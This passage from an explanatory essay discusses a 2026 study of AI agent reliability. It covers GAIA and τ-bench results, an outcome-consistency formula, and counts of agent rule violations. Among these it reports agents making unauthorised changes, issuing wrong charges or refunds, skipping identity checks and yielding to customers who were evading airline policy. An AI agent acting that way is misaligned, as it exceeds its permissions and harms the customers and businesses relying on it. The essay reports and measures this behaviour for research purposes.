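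Only one of these studies, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers models released over a long period. It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench that an earlier audit had found to be sound. Each agent tried every task five times. The study also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats to see how well performance held up.

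They conclude that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose considerably. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer agents' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke fewer rules. But their results still varied between attempts at the same task, and on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures.

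Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so this isn't evidence that many failures survive better models. If an agent solves a task in a fraction p of its attempts, their measure of outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)².

| Attempts solved | Failure rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 of 5 | 80% | 0.36 |
| 2 of 5 | 60% | 0.04 |
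| 3 of 5 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 4 of 5 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 5 of 5 | 0% | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. If a newer model solves the same task in four of five attempts, the failure rate falls from 100% to 20%, but consistency also falls, from 1.00 to 0.36. Consistency is useful for deciding whether to trust an agent unsupervised, since an unpredictable 20% failure rate is a problem. But when consistency stays flat from one model to the next, the old failures may still have been fixed.

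A language model read their τ-bench traces and looked for four kinds of rule violation: unauthorised changes, wrong charges or refunds, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the airline's policy. The most recent leading models committed markedly fewer violations overall, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind in every model. Someone in 2024 could have correctly predicted the most common kind but badly overestimated how often it would occur.

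With little extra effort, a researcher could also use these runs to test prediction properly by setting aside the 2026 models, forecasting the rate of each violation from the older ones, and checking whether the forecast beats equal shrinkage. Since the results are already public, the forecast would have to come from a rule fixed in advance, and 26 tasks would give only a rough answer. This would still test the claim more directly than another comparison of models at one date.
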